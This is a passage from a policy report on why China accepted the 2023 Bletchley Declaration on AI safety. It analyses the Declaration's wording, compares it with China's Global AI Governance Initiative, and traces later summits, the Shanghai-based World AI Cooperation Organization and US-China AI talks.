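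Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Declaration, 18 had no part in the testing statement, including China, India, Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands. Most of the others left out had no large AI industry, but China had one. By one estimate, its companies had launched 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total. Australia was included in the statement although it had no leading developer.

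| Result of the summit | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union | Yes |
| "State of the Science" report, 2 November | All the countries at the summit | Yes |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November | Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies | No |

### The Declaration, clause by clause

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is about three pages long. It opens with the benefits of AI and says that people should design and use it in a safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" way. The second paragraph calls for AI to be used for health, education, food security and the UN's development goals. The third covers existing risks such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. Governments that had signed up to earlier international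 principles on AI would have found little to object to in these paragraphs.

The new material in the Bletchley Declaration is in its fourth paragraph, which covers "frontier" AI and some specialised systems that could do harm. The declaration gives two sources of danger: deliberate misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a system that does something its makers never wanted. It says that people do not fully understand what these models can do, and that the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology are especially worrying. In the paragraph's strongest sentence, it finds "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

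China had gone further than in its summer statements. In July its UN ambassador had spoken of "risks beyond human control" without saying how bad they might be. The Declaration says there is a "potential" for catastrophe, which could happen by accident. The wording is still cautious, and the parties conclude that it is urgent to understand the risks better and find out what to do about them.

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Declaration that the governments accepted, although people at the summit used such language. On the day of the Declaration, Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired a roundtable on loss of control. According to the British summary, the participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. They also thought that "potentially even a pause" in some kinds of development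 might be suitable. The Declaration includes neither idea, and it refers to "issues of control" rather than "loss of control".

The omission cannot be attributed to China alone. Chinese leaders did not use the word "extinction" about AI in their main statements that year, but Sunak himself called loss of control an "unlikely but extreme" case. Many people at the summit wanted more attention for present harms such as bias and election interference. Worried and sceptical governments could both accept the word "catastrophic".

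The fifth paragraph is about working together. The countries agree that they should consider rules that are "pro-innovation and proportionate", and that they may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". On frontier AI, they promise to cooperate more closely to identify the risks, understand them "and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide whether to act.

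In the sixth paragraph, the parties call for help for developing countries. The seventh gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, through testing and other measures. The parties "encourage" these developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous abilities, but no developer had to promise anything. The passage barely applied to China's companies in 2023, because most of their models fell short of the frontier.

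The eighth paragraph sets a two-part agenda: a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and "respective risk-based policies" in each country. The second part comes closest to a commitment on domestic policy. It mentions tests, measures of risk and more public research, but countries will collaborate "as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". China could reasonably have said that its existing rules on algorithms and generative AI already counted as a risk-based policy. In the last two paragraphs, the countries support an international network of safety research and a continuing dialogue, and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

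### What "signing" meant

Sunak said that every nation at the summit had "signed" the Declaration, and most newspapers used the same word. The Australian Government also described itself as a signatory. Yet the published text has no signatures. It ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were", and the Chair's Summary says only that the countries "agreed" to it. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), the first Reuters report, said that Britain had published a declaration "agreed with" countries including the United States and China. Most likely each government told the British hosts that it accepted the final wording, and the hosts then added its name to the list.

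Acceptance still mattered, because attending the summit was probably not enough to get a country onto the list. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) counted New Zealand among the nations attending, but New Zealand was not on the list in 2023. The government page now includes a note that it "joined the commitment" on 23 October 2024. China could presumably have attended, made its speech and stayed off the list too.

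The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It does not set out how states consent to be bound or when it takes effect, as a treaty normally would. It creates no body to monitor compliance and sets no penalties. Its strongest verb is "resolve", which it uses four times, each for a commitment so loose that a government could claim to have kept it while doing very little. The parties resolve to work together, to intensify their cooperation, to support a research network and to keep up a global dialogue.

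The text contained hardly any commitments that China could break, which somewhat weakens Truss's objection that China would not abide by what it agreed to. The text was equally weak for every party, and this disappointed some people at the time. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the Indian company Wipro, hoped for "real teeth" at the next summit, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

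### Phrases that suited Beijing

Several expressions in the Declaration match what Chinese diplomats had been asking for. All of them also suited somebody else.

| Wording in the Declaration | Chinese position it fits | Others with a reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" (six times) | No exclusive clubs, and a say for every country | India, Brazil, Kenya and other countries outside the G7 |
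| "Digital divide" and "development gap" | Wu's call to close the "intelligence gap" | The same countries, and Britain, which announced an £80 million programme with partners for AI in Africa |
| "National circumstances" (twice) | The ambassador's request in July for rules that fit "national conditions" | Britain, which did not want to "rush to regulate", and the United States |
| "Existing international fora" (four times) | A central role for the United Nations | Members of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, which had their own work on AI |

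No participant seems to have published the drafts or said who asked for which words. Britain published the Declaration on the opening day, so officials must have settled most of the wording in private beforehand. There is some evidence that the phrase "existing international fora" did not come from China. On 4 September, two weeks before it made its invitation to China public, the UK government (2023) promised to build on work at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere.

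The Declaration's omissions suggest that China did not get all it wanted. The text does not say that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Unlike Xi's initiative, it does not criticise technology monopolies or limits on trade. It also says nothing about open-source models. It mentions the United Nations only in the name of the development goals, and gives the UN no special place among the existing forums.

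In return, China accepted some language it probably would not have chosen. The text refers to human rights three times and to "fundamental freedoms" once. This was a small concession, since Beijing has long had its own interpretation of human rights and puts economic development first among them. The word "democracy" does not appear, even though participants at the summit had raised concerns about AI's effects on democracy and elections. Its absence made the text easier for China and several other governments on the list to accept.

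### How each side told the story

Xinhua's English report of 1 November did not mention the Declaration. It described Wu's speech, the delegation's efforts to promote Xi's initiative, and China's wish for an international mechanism "with universal participation". *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), a China Daily report, also led with China's willingness to talk and to help build an "open, fair, and effective" framework. Both reports presented China as having come mainly to offer its own proposals, and gave the British text little or no attention.

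Global Times was more direct about the danger. Its article *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) reported that the Declaration "posits artificial intelligence (AI) poses catastrophic risk to humanity", omitting the Declaration's word "potential". Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, told the newspaper that people would one day look back on the Declaration as the origin of AI governance. Li also thought China could speak for developing countries and offer them an alternative to Western rules, under which companies could sell AI first and regulation would follow when needed.

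The same article accused the West of hypocrisy. The analysts it quoted said that Western countries tried to "entice" China into cooperating on some issues while cracking down on it over others. Qin An, a security expert at a Chinese police law society, said that the "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" against China. The article cited Dowden's remark about the second day as proof. The complaint had some basis, since within about two weeks Washington had tightened its chip controls and Britain had kept China out of the meeting on testing. But Britain had also resisted strong pressure at home to exclude China altogether, as the newspaper had acknowledged in an editorial the day before.

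These reports were in English, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wanted the world to see its role in the summit than of what most Chinese people read about it.

British ministers presented China's participation as a diplomatic success. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. Donelan called the presence of Chinese officials "massive". Sunak was more modest when he talked to Elon Musk afterwards, calling China's acceptance of the same communiqué as everyone else "a good start".

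Sunak also made the agreement sound firmer than it was. He said the shared statement covered the risk of "even losing control of AI completely", but its wording was "issues of control". A week later, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a report by his ministers, said that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed to measures that included testing models before and after release. It did not mention that 18 of the 28 countries had taken no part in that agreement. Nor did it name China, whose invitation had caused so much anger in Parliament.

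## Was China's Global AI Governance Initiative a rival to the Bletchley process?

In 2023 the Initiative competed with the British summit over who should write the rules for AI, and much less over AI's risks. China accepted the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after launching the Initiative, and kept attending the later summits. It did not have a competing institution until July 2026, when 29 countries signed a treaty to create a Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai. The organisation's main purpose is to spread AI to poorer countries, so its overlap with the Bletchley process is limited.

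### The launch in Beijing

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum brings together countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, many of them poor, and the 2023 forum marked the programme's tenth anniversary. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before. On the day of the speech, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of bullying and told it to drop the controls.

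Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) used the coincidence to contrast Chinese openness with an American "blockade". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst in Beijing, told the newspaper that countries lagging behind in AI should help set the rules "instead of being spectators". The article complained that Western countries were writing rules in their own interest but did not mention the British summit.

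The new chip rules can hardly have prompted the Initiative, since an eleven-point text and a speech by Xi take longer than a day to prepare. The British summit is a more likely prompt. China's invitation had been public for about a month, so its officials had time to publish their own principles first. Huang called the timing "striking" and pointed out that the G7, a group of rich democracies, was also about to resume its talks on AI rules. But the anniversary probably determined the forum's date, and Xi had already proposed an AI study group to the BRICS countries, a bloc of large emerging economies, in August. Beijing would probably have published something that autumn even without the Bletchley summit.

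China's leadership clearly wanted the initiative to attract attention. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, the political scientist Naoko Eto pointed out that Xi had announced it in person at an international conference, as he had done with three earlier "global initiatives" on development, security and civilisation. By contrast, Beijing seldom mentioned its 2020 data security initiative after Wang Yi, then foreign minister, launched it. Eto also saw the AI text's release in both English and Chinese as a sign that Beijing wanted to reach foreigners quickly, although she wrote that the document is "short and lacks depth".

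### What the full text says

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has fewer than a thousand words in English. It begins by saying that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity" and that the technology brings "unpredictable risks", then lists eleven points.

The fifth point comes closest to the Western warnings. It calls on countries to set up testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different grades and categories of system. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace what they build. The Initiative doesn't specify who would carry out the tests, or what result would keep a model off the market.

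The fourth point calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or "social system", a phrase that covers one-party states. It also calls for developers to make AI available to the public on open-source terms. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and the disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase clearly refers to measures like the American export controls.

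The final point supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This wording is quite cautious, since China promised only to support discussions and did not indicate what powers such an institution should have.

The Global AI Governance Initiative also asks companies to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and governments to fight misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It calls on major powers in particular to be prudent with military AI. Other points cover privacy, discrimination and ethics reviews. The Chinese text lists democracy among humanity's common values, a word the Bletchley Declaration never uses.

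China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a shorter, blander account of the Initiative on the day of the launch, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It mentioned risk-based testing, exclusive groups and the UN institution. But it left out the passages on human control and terrorism, which a Western safety researcher would have liked best, and the one on coercive measures, the sharpest complaint against Washington.

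China's practice did not always match the text. The editors of Huang's article noted that the call for open-source AI was awkward because the Cyberspace Administration had recently blocked Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | "Unpredictable risks", misuse by terrorists and criminals, manipulation of public opinion, bias, loss of privacy | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI through misuse or failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also bias, privacy and deceptive content |
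| Who decides | All countries by consensus, with respect for differences in national policy | Each government, which acts "as appropriate" |
| Forum | Perhaps a new institution under the United Nations | Existing international forums, a research network and further summits |
| Developing countries | Equal rights, more say in governance, and assistance | Help to build capacity and close the digital divide |
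| Technology access | Open-source release, and no blocking of supply chains | Nothing on open-source models or trade restrictions |
| Safety testing | A system graded by risk level, with no tester named | Developers of the most powerful systems should test them, and governments should develop ways to do so |

The two texts do not contradict each other on any point compared here, so a government could accept both. They differ most on the forum and on access to technology. On risk, the British-led text is narrower and more alarming. It singles out the most capable models and describes what they might do, whereas the Chinese text covers every kind of AI and names no disaster.

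### The case that it was a rival

Eto thought Xi's government probably saw "the process of AI-related rule-making itself" as a competition. On this reading, Xi's audience of Belt and Road countries mattered. China had some of the world's most advanced technology but addressed them as a fellow developing country, which set it apart from the governments about to meet in England. Eto also expected Beijing to appeal to non-interference to protect its domestic AI rules from foreign criticism.

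China's choice of the United Nations supports the same conclusion. Huang argued that developing countries control decisions there, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, a body of mostly rich economies. That is true of the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, but less so of the Security Council, where the United States and Britain can veto substantive resolutions. By favouring the UN, China could win support from developing countries while resisting American chip policy.

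Some Western critics of the British summit made arguments that supported China's position. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote on a London School of Economics blog that week that the summit was not truly global. The British government had said that it was inviting "a small number of countries". Lehuedé thought the focus on misuse and loss of control reflected the interests of the AI industry and left out harms that people were already suffering. Residents of a working-class district of Santiago, in Chile, were fighting a Google data centre expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a drought. In Kenya, people who labelled data for AI systems earned less than two dollars an hour. He wrote that China was engaging with developing countries "in a much more decisive way".

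The criticism of the summit's agenda is fair, but the comparison makes China look better than it should. Chile and Kenya were both among the 28 countries at Bletchley, while China issued the Initiative alone, with no other signatories. The Initiative doesn't mention data workers or water either, and it refers to climate change and biodiversity only as problems that AI could help solve.

Britain did give some grounds for the complaint about exclusive groups. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, described a closed session on the second day in which Sunak met other Western leaders and company heads without China. They discussed, among other things, how best to engage countries including China.

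### The case that it was a complement

Huang saw much in the Initiative that Western governments could work with. Its proposal for testing AI by level of risk resembled those of the United States, Britain and the European Union, and China shared their concern about terrorists. Huang recommended cooperating on these shared dangers, as rival powers do on nuclear weapons and climate change, without compromising on values.

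But similar wording does not prove much about China's intentions. Huang also recalled that China had signed a UNESCO declaration in 2021 that called for an end to mass surveillance, which the Chinese state practises on a large scale. If Beijing could accept that text and change nothing, it could do the same with the safety language it borrowed in 2023.

Wu Zhaohui's promotion of the Initiative at Bletchley shows that Beijing thought it could take part in the summit and still advance its own principles. His speech could suggest that the Initiative was not a rival, since a government that wanted the summit to fail could have stayed away. But a government competing for influence would also have wanted to present its principles there.

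Other governments also remained willing to talk to China after it launched the Initiative. On 15 November, four weeks after the launch, Xi and President Biden agreed to hold official talks on AI. Eto, who was suspicious of Beijing's motives, still thought other countries needed China in an international framework and might agree with it on modest rules, such as watermarks for AI-generated images.

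The 2023 evidence does not settle whether the initiative was a rival to the Bletchley process. China's actions over the next three years are a better guide, because a real rival would have drawn countries away from the summits or built something to replace them.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

China attended the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government welcomed China's in-person attendance, with people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also listed China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial part, again excluding it from the top-level meeting.

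The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the first day of the Seoul summit, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. On the second day, ministers agreed a longer statement, promising to work out when a model's risks become severe, for instance because it can evade human oversight, and to develop guidelines for testing. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the meetings but was not part of this agreement.

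This is the clearest case of China declining something the Bletchley process produced, since China attended and the subject was close to its own principle of human control. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with the names of 27 countries and the European Union. Brazil and Ireland, which had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand had joined.

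The Seoul summit also produced a plan to link the new government institutes that test AI models. KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced a first meeting in San Francisco for later that year. Nine countries and the European Union formed the network in November 2024. China was not among them. It did not yet have a safety institute of its own, and the network began as a link between such institutes, which explains China's absence as much as reluctance does.

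By the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States was at odds with most other participants. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Vice President JD Vance said there that the American priority was to win the AI race, and treated worries about safety as a hindrance. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in Delhi, the American delegation promoted the "dominance" of American chips and models. Both the United States and China were willing to endorse that summit's general declaration.

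China therefore accepted the broad statements at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi but took no part in the more specific agreements on testing and thresholds. The pattern continued in November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to a report in The Next Web that month. Because both leading AI powers stayed out, China's absence is poor evidence that Beijing had chosen a Chinese alternative instead.

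### The United Nations

China's first practical step after the Initiative was a resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. Basu, a researcher on digital governance, describes it as linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The United States supported it, and Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, mentions that China had in turn co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI safety. Such resolutions aren't binding, but the two governments were at least willing to cooperate on AI at the UN.

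China also helped form a Group of Friends for international cooperation on AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia. According to Basu, the group includes 80 countries and UN bodies. It holds seminars and other events, and focuses on who can use AI, a question the Bletchley process had largely left to others.

In July 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed this up with the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published at a conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology through data centres, open-source communities, shared data and the use of AI in industry and public services. The tenth point, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a testing system and the sharing of information about threats. Another point suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, a practical idea that was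 not in the 2023 text.

The plan mentions "controllability" but omits the earlier statement that AI must always remain under human control. It also drops the attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures, and calls on countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers". By then, Beijing was apparently trying to attract partners and had less reason to quarrel with Washington in the text.

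The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing digital technology and supports two new UN bodies: a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry again described the UN as the main channel for AI governance, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

### The organisation in Shanghai

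On the day the action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Few governments were quick to support it. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries used Chinese AI and attended Chinese seminars but had not backed the new institution. Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join.

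Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, in remarks quoted by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

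The new organisation differs from the Initiative's plan in one important respect. The Initiative had referred to an institution within the UN framework, but the organisation is independent and, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out, outside the UN system. China hosted the headquarters and, according to Hajdari, was staffing it from its own ministries, both of which would have been harder to arrange in a UN agency. The treaty does commit the organisation to working towards convergence with the UN's own talks. Basu expected Beijing to use the organisation to settle positions among friendly countries before taking them to the UN.

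Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, went through the treaty article by article. The treaty has four purposes: making AI available to all, widening cooperation, narrowing the gap in access, and dealing jointly with the risks. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training, aligning rules and technical standards, and building open-source systems. Military AI is outside its remit. The functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models for dangerous abilities, which was the main practical work of the Bletchley process.

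In the Central European Institute of Asian Studies' *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), research fellow Veronika Blablová gave the least dramatic reading of the organization. On the evidence so far, she thought, it looked like a way to group together things China was already doing with individual countries, and people were wrong to see it mostly as a body for setting norms. She added that it could even improve safety if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models, some of which were easier to trick into harmful behaviour than Western ones.

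Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 was more worried. He argued in the same publication that China did not need to replace existing forums. Officials who train together and adopt the same technical standards gradually come to see those standards as normal, and their governments can then promote them elsewhere. The treaty gives the organisation the means to do this. But even Caster thought China's bid for leadership was so far "more aspirational than impactful".

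### Members, money and rules

The Shanghai organisation has gained members quickly. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37. Sixteen are in Asia, including Russia, which the list places there, and 13 are in Africa. By November Xinhua put the number of founding members at 38. The United States, Britain, the European Union and India, the largest developing country, are not members. A Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC gives the 37 nearly half of the world's population, though two-fifths is closer, and China accounts for more than 40% of the members' combined population.

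Only four of the 37 had been at Bletchley: China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Most of the others had never belonged to the Bletchley process, so China did not take them away from it. Far more governments endorsed the summit statements in Paris and Delhi than the one at Bletchley, but by then the summits had moved away from catastrophic risk. When France returned to testing and incident warnings in November 2026, only five other countries signed with it.

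Neither side clearly gained much money. The Shanghai treaty provides for annual contributions from members, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other governments may also give money if the organisation's council approves. Magliveras found that the treaty leaves the details to later financial rules. The firmest promise came from Xi, who offered developing countries a total of 5,000 places over five years for training people to use AI models. On the Bletchley side, governments paid for their own safety institutes to examine models, and Britain had started its institute's predecessor with £100 million.

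The Bletchley process has produced more rules, though nobody can enforce them. Different groups of its members have agreed to test frontier models and to define the point at which risks become severe. The Shanghai organisation has adopted no rules so far, but Magliveras thought it might later issue legally binding principles without another treaty, which he did not expect from the UN's panel and dialogue.

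China would not have a veto over such decisions. The council is to decide by consensus, as the 2023 Initiative recommended, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 38 members, a decision would need 26 at the meeting and could pass with as few as 18 votes, less than half of the membership. In practice, though, China would seldom be outvoted, because it is the host country and main supplier of technology.

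The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Magliveras warned that such a low threshold could produce an organisation with so few members that two would be enough to hold a meeting.

Joining the Shanghai organisation has not so far meant leaving other international AI efforts. Indonesia and Kenya signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks before they joined, and Kenya had also been a founding member of the network of safety institutes.

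## What did China stand to gain or lose by signing?

China stood to gain more than it risked by accepting the Bletchley Declaration. It gained a place at later meetings and a reputation for cooperation, and no Chinese company had to change anything. Beijing may also have hoped that helping with safety would persuade Washington to loosen its chip controls. If so, it was disappointed, because Washington was willing to discuss AI risks but not to relax the controls in return for cooperation.

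### The options in October 2023

The United States widened its chip controls two weeks before the summit. China had accepted Britain's invitation, but on 30 October Chatham House thought it was leaving room to withdraw at the last minute, particularly because of the new American rules. To the think tank, China seemed interested in the British project "but not without conditions". No Chinese official is known to have named a condition in public.

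China could stay away, attend without signing, or attend and sign.

| Consideration | Stay away | Attend without signing | Attend and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat where others discuss rules | None, though China keeps its seat at the UN | A seat for two days, with a weaker claim to the next one | A seat, and a good claim to later ones |
| Information about frontier models | Only what companies and governments publish | Whatever delegates hear in the discussions | The same, and probably a part in the scientific report |
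| Contrast with US restrictions | A protest against them, but China looks uncooperative too | Blurred, because China also refuses something | Strong, because China cooperates two weeks after new chip rules |
| Endorsing a British-led forum | No endorsement | A little | Some, though China can promote its own initiative there |
| Being bound | No risk | No risk | Very little, because the text has no legal force |

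Staying away would have been China's clearest protest against the chip rules. But Xi's new initiative condemned exclusive groups, so turning down an invitation would have looked odd.

A Chinese refusal to sign would have been the main news of the summit, whereas hardly anyone noticed that New Zealand was not among the signatories. Beijing would have had to explain its objection to a mild text that India, Brazil and Kenya had all accepted.

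The information on offer had limited value. Britain had said it would share innovations only with allies, and the leading American companies had published their safety policies before the summit. Chinese delegates could mainly learn which dangers worried other governments and how those governments planned to regulate AI. Even so, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that a key motive for China in international discussions of AI was to gain insight and influence. Another, he said, was to look like "a responsible power who is willing to play a leadership role".

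China's main loss from signing was that it could no longer easily dismiss AI catastrophe as a Western obsession, since it had accepted that frontier AI might cause one, even by accident. Chinese scientists who wanted stricter rules could also quote their own government's position.

China's companies risked even less than its government did. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote in The Wire China that Alibaba and Tencent had sent lower-level regional leaders, while the main Western companies sent chief executives or other very senior people. Baidu was invited but did not attend, probably because officials had not given it clear guidance. Triolo expected Beijing to see voluntary commitments on testing as a product of the United States or "like-minded" countries, and doubted it would let Chinese companies sign them. Unlike most of the Declaration, a company's promise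 to let governments test its models would have had practical consequences.

### The case that signing was tactical

Even a government that did not believe in the danger could have had good reasons to sign. China gave up nothing by signing, and refusing would have helped the people who wanted it kept out. Liz Truss had argued that nobody could expect China to keep an agreement. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, published by a London venture capital firm's Air Street Press, similarly argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, especially before they had agreed on the issues among themselves. If China had then refused a text this mild, these critics could have cited the refusal as proof, and the hosts of the next summit would have found it easier to invite only their allies.

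Cooperation on safety also gave China an argument against the chip controls. Triolo made a version of it within weeks of the summit. The controls covered the hardware that Chinese companies needed to train large models, and he thought they were "working strongly against" any effort to persuade Beijing to let those companies take full part in Western safety schemes. A Chinese diplomat could easily turn that into an offer to have Chinese developers join the schemes if Washington eased the controls. The offer would sound more credible from a government that had already signed the summit's declaration.

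But American officials could also use the Declaration to defend the chip controls. By signing, China accepted the premise that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and an official could argue from this that keeping the necessary chips from a distrusted rival is a safety measure. This makes relief on chips a less convincing motive than access and reputation, which did not depend on how Americans interpreted the text.

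Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who suspected that officials had cleared the scientists' October paper, came closest to the tactical reading at the time. He told Henshall and Gordon that American diplomats had often tried to separate shared problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, from the wider rivalry, but had found that China "chronically subordinates" them to its manoeuvring against the United States. He also put some of the blame on Washington, which he said had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI.

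Drexel also suggested that Chinese leaders might push for strict international safety rules to slow American developers down if they concluded that the export controls made it impossible to keep pace with the United States. China did not do this at Bletchley. There is no sign that it asked for tougher wording on frontier developers, and strict rules would probably have limited the open release of models that Wu Zhaohui called for. Chinese leaders either still expected to catch up or did not think the summit could slow anyone down.

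### Why some analysts wanted China there anyway

Several analysts thought engaging China was worthwhile, and most of their arguments would hold even if China's motives were selfish. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall and Gordon that the invitation was important because China and the United States were the two main developers of frontier models. Robert Trager of Oxford compared the situation to 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two did not have good relations then, but both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trager also doubted that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI in the long run, though he believed many in the US government hoped they would be.

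The comparison supports talking to a rival. It is less useful for judging the value of the Bletchley text, because the 1968 treaty was legally binding and provided for international inspections in countries without nuclear weapons.

Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre was more enthusiastic. Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, quoted him as calling the Declaration "very significant" because the two biggest technology powers had put their differences aside. Sim described it as the first international agreement that both had signed since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. That comparison makes the Declaration seem stronger than it was, since the fishing agreement is a treaty that restricts what its parties may do. Ghiasy was right, however, to call AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the meeting that Xi and President Biden were expected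 to hold that month.

### Woodside, November 2023

Xi and Biden met in Woodside, California, on 15 November, two weeks after the summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between their governments. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced the talks in two sentences and did not mention risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

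At Woodside, Xi urged the United States to "not scheme to suppress or contain China", according to Chinese state media cited by CNN (2023). In the Chinese government's account of the meeting, he also said that American export controls seriously harmed China's legitimate interests, and he called on Washington to lift its unilateral sanctions. But neither government's account describes relief from the controls as a condition for talks on AI.

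Biden refused, telling Xi that the United States would go on taking "necessary actions" to stop others from using its advanced technology against its security, without unduly limiting trade. The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day that American opponents of the talks were warning Biden not to trust a communist government on rules for AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China therefore had a chance to complain directly to the department that runs the chip controls.

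Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The other Chinese participants came from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the ministry's account. Both American leaders were technology specialists, whereas Yang handled relations with the United States and its neighbours. Beijing may have seen the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, although foreign ministries often lead talks between governments whatever the subject.

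Each side described its approach to the risks of AI and then raised a grievance. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". As Keaten and Chan noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Besides the chip controls, China could have meant Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The Chinese also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States.

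Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". The two sides did not announce a date for another round. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security, wrote that the Geneva meeting was still the two sides' last official dialogue on AI. The change of administration in Washington probably explains part of the gap since then.

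### Lima and the nuclear understanding

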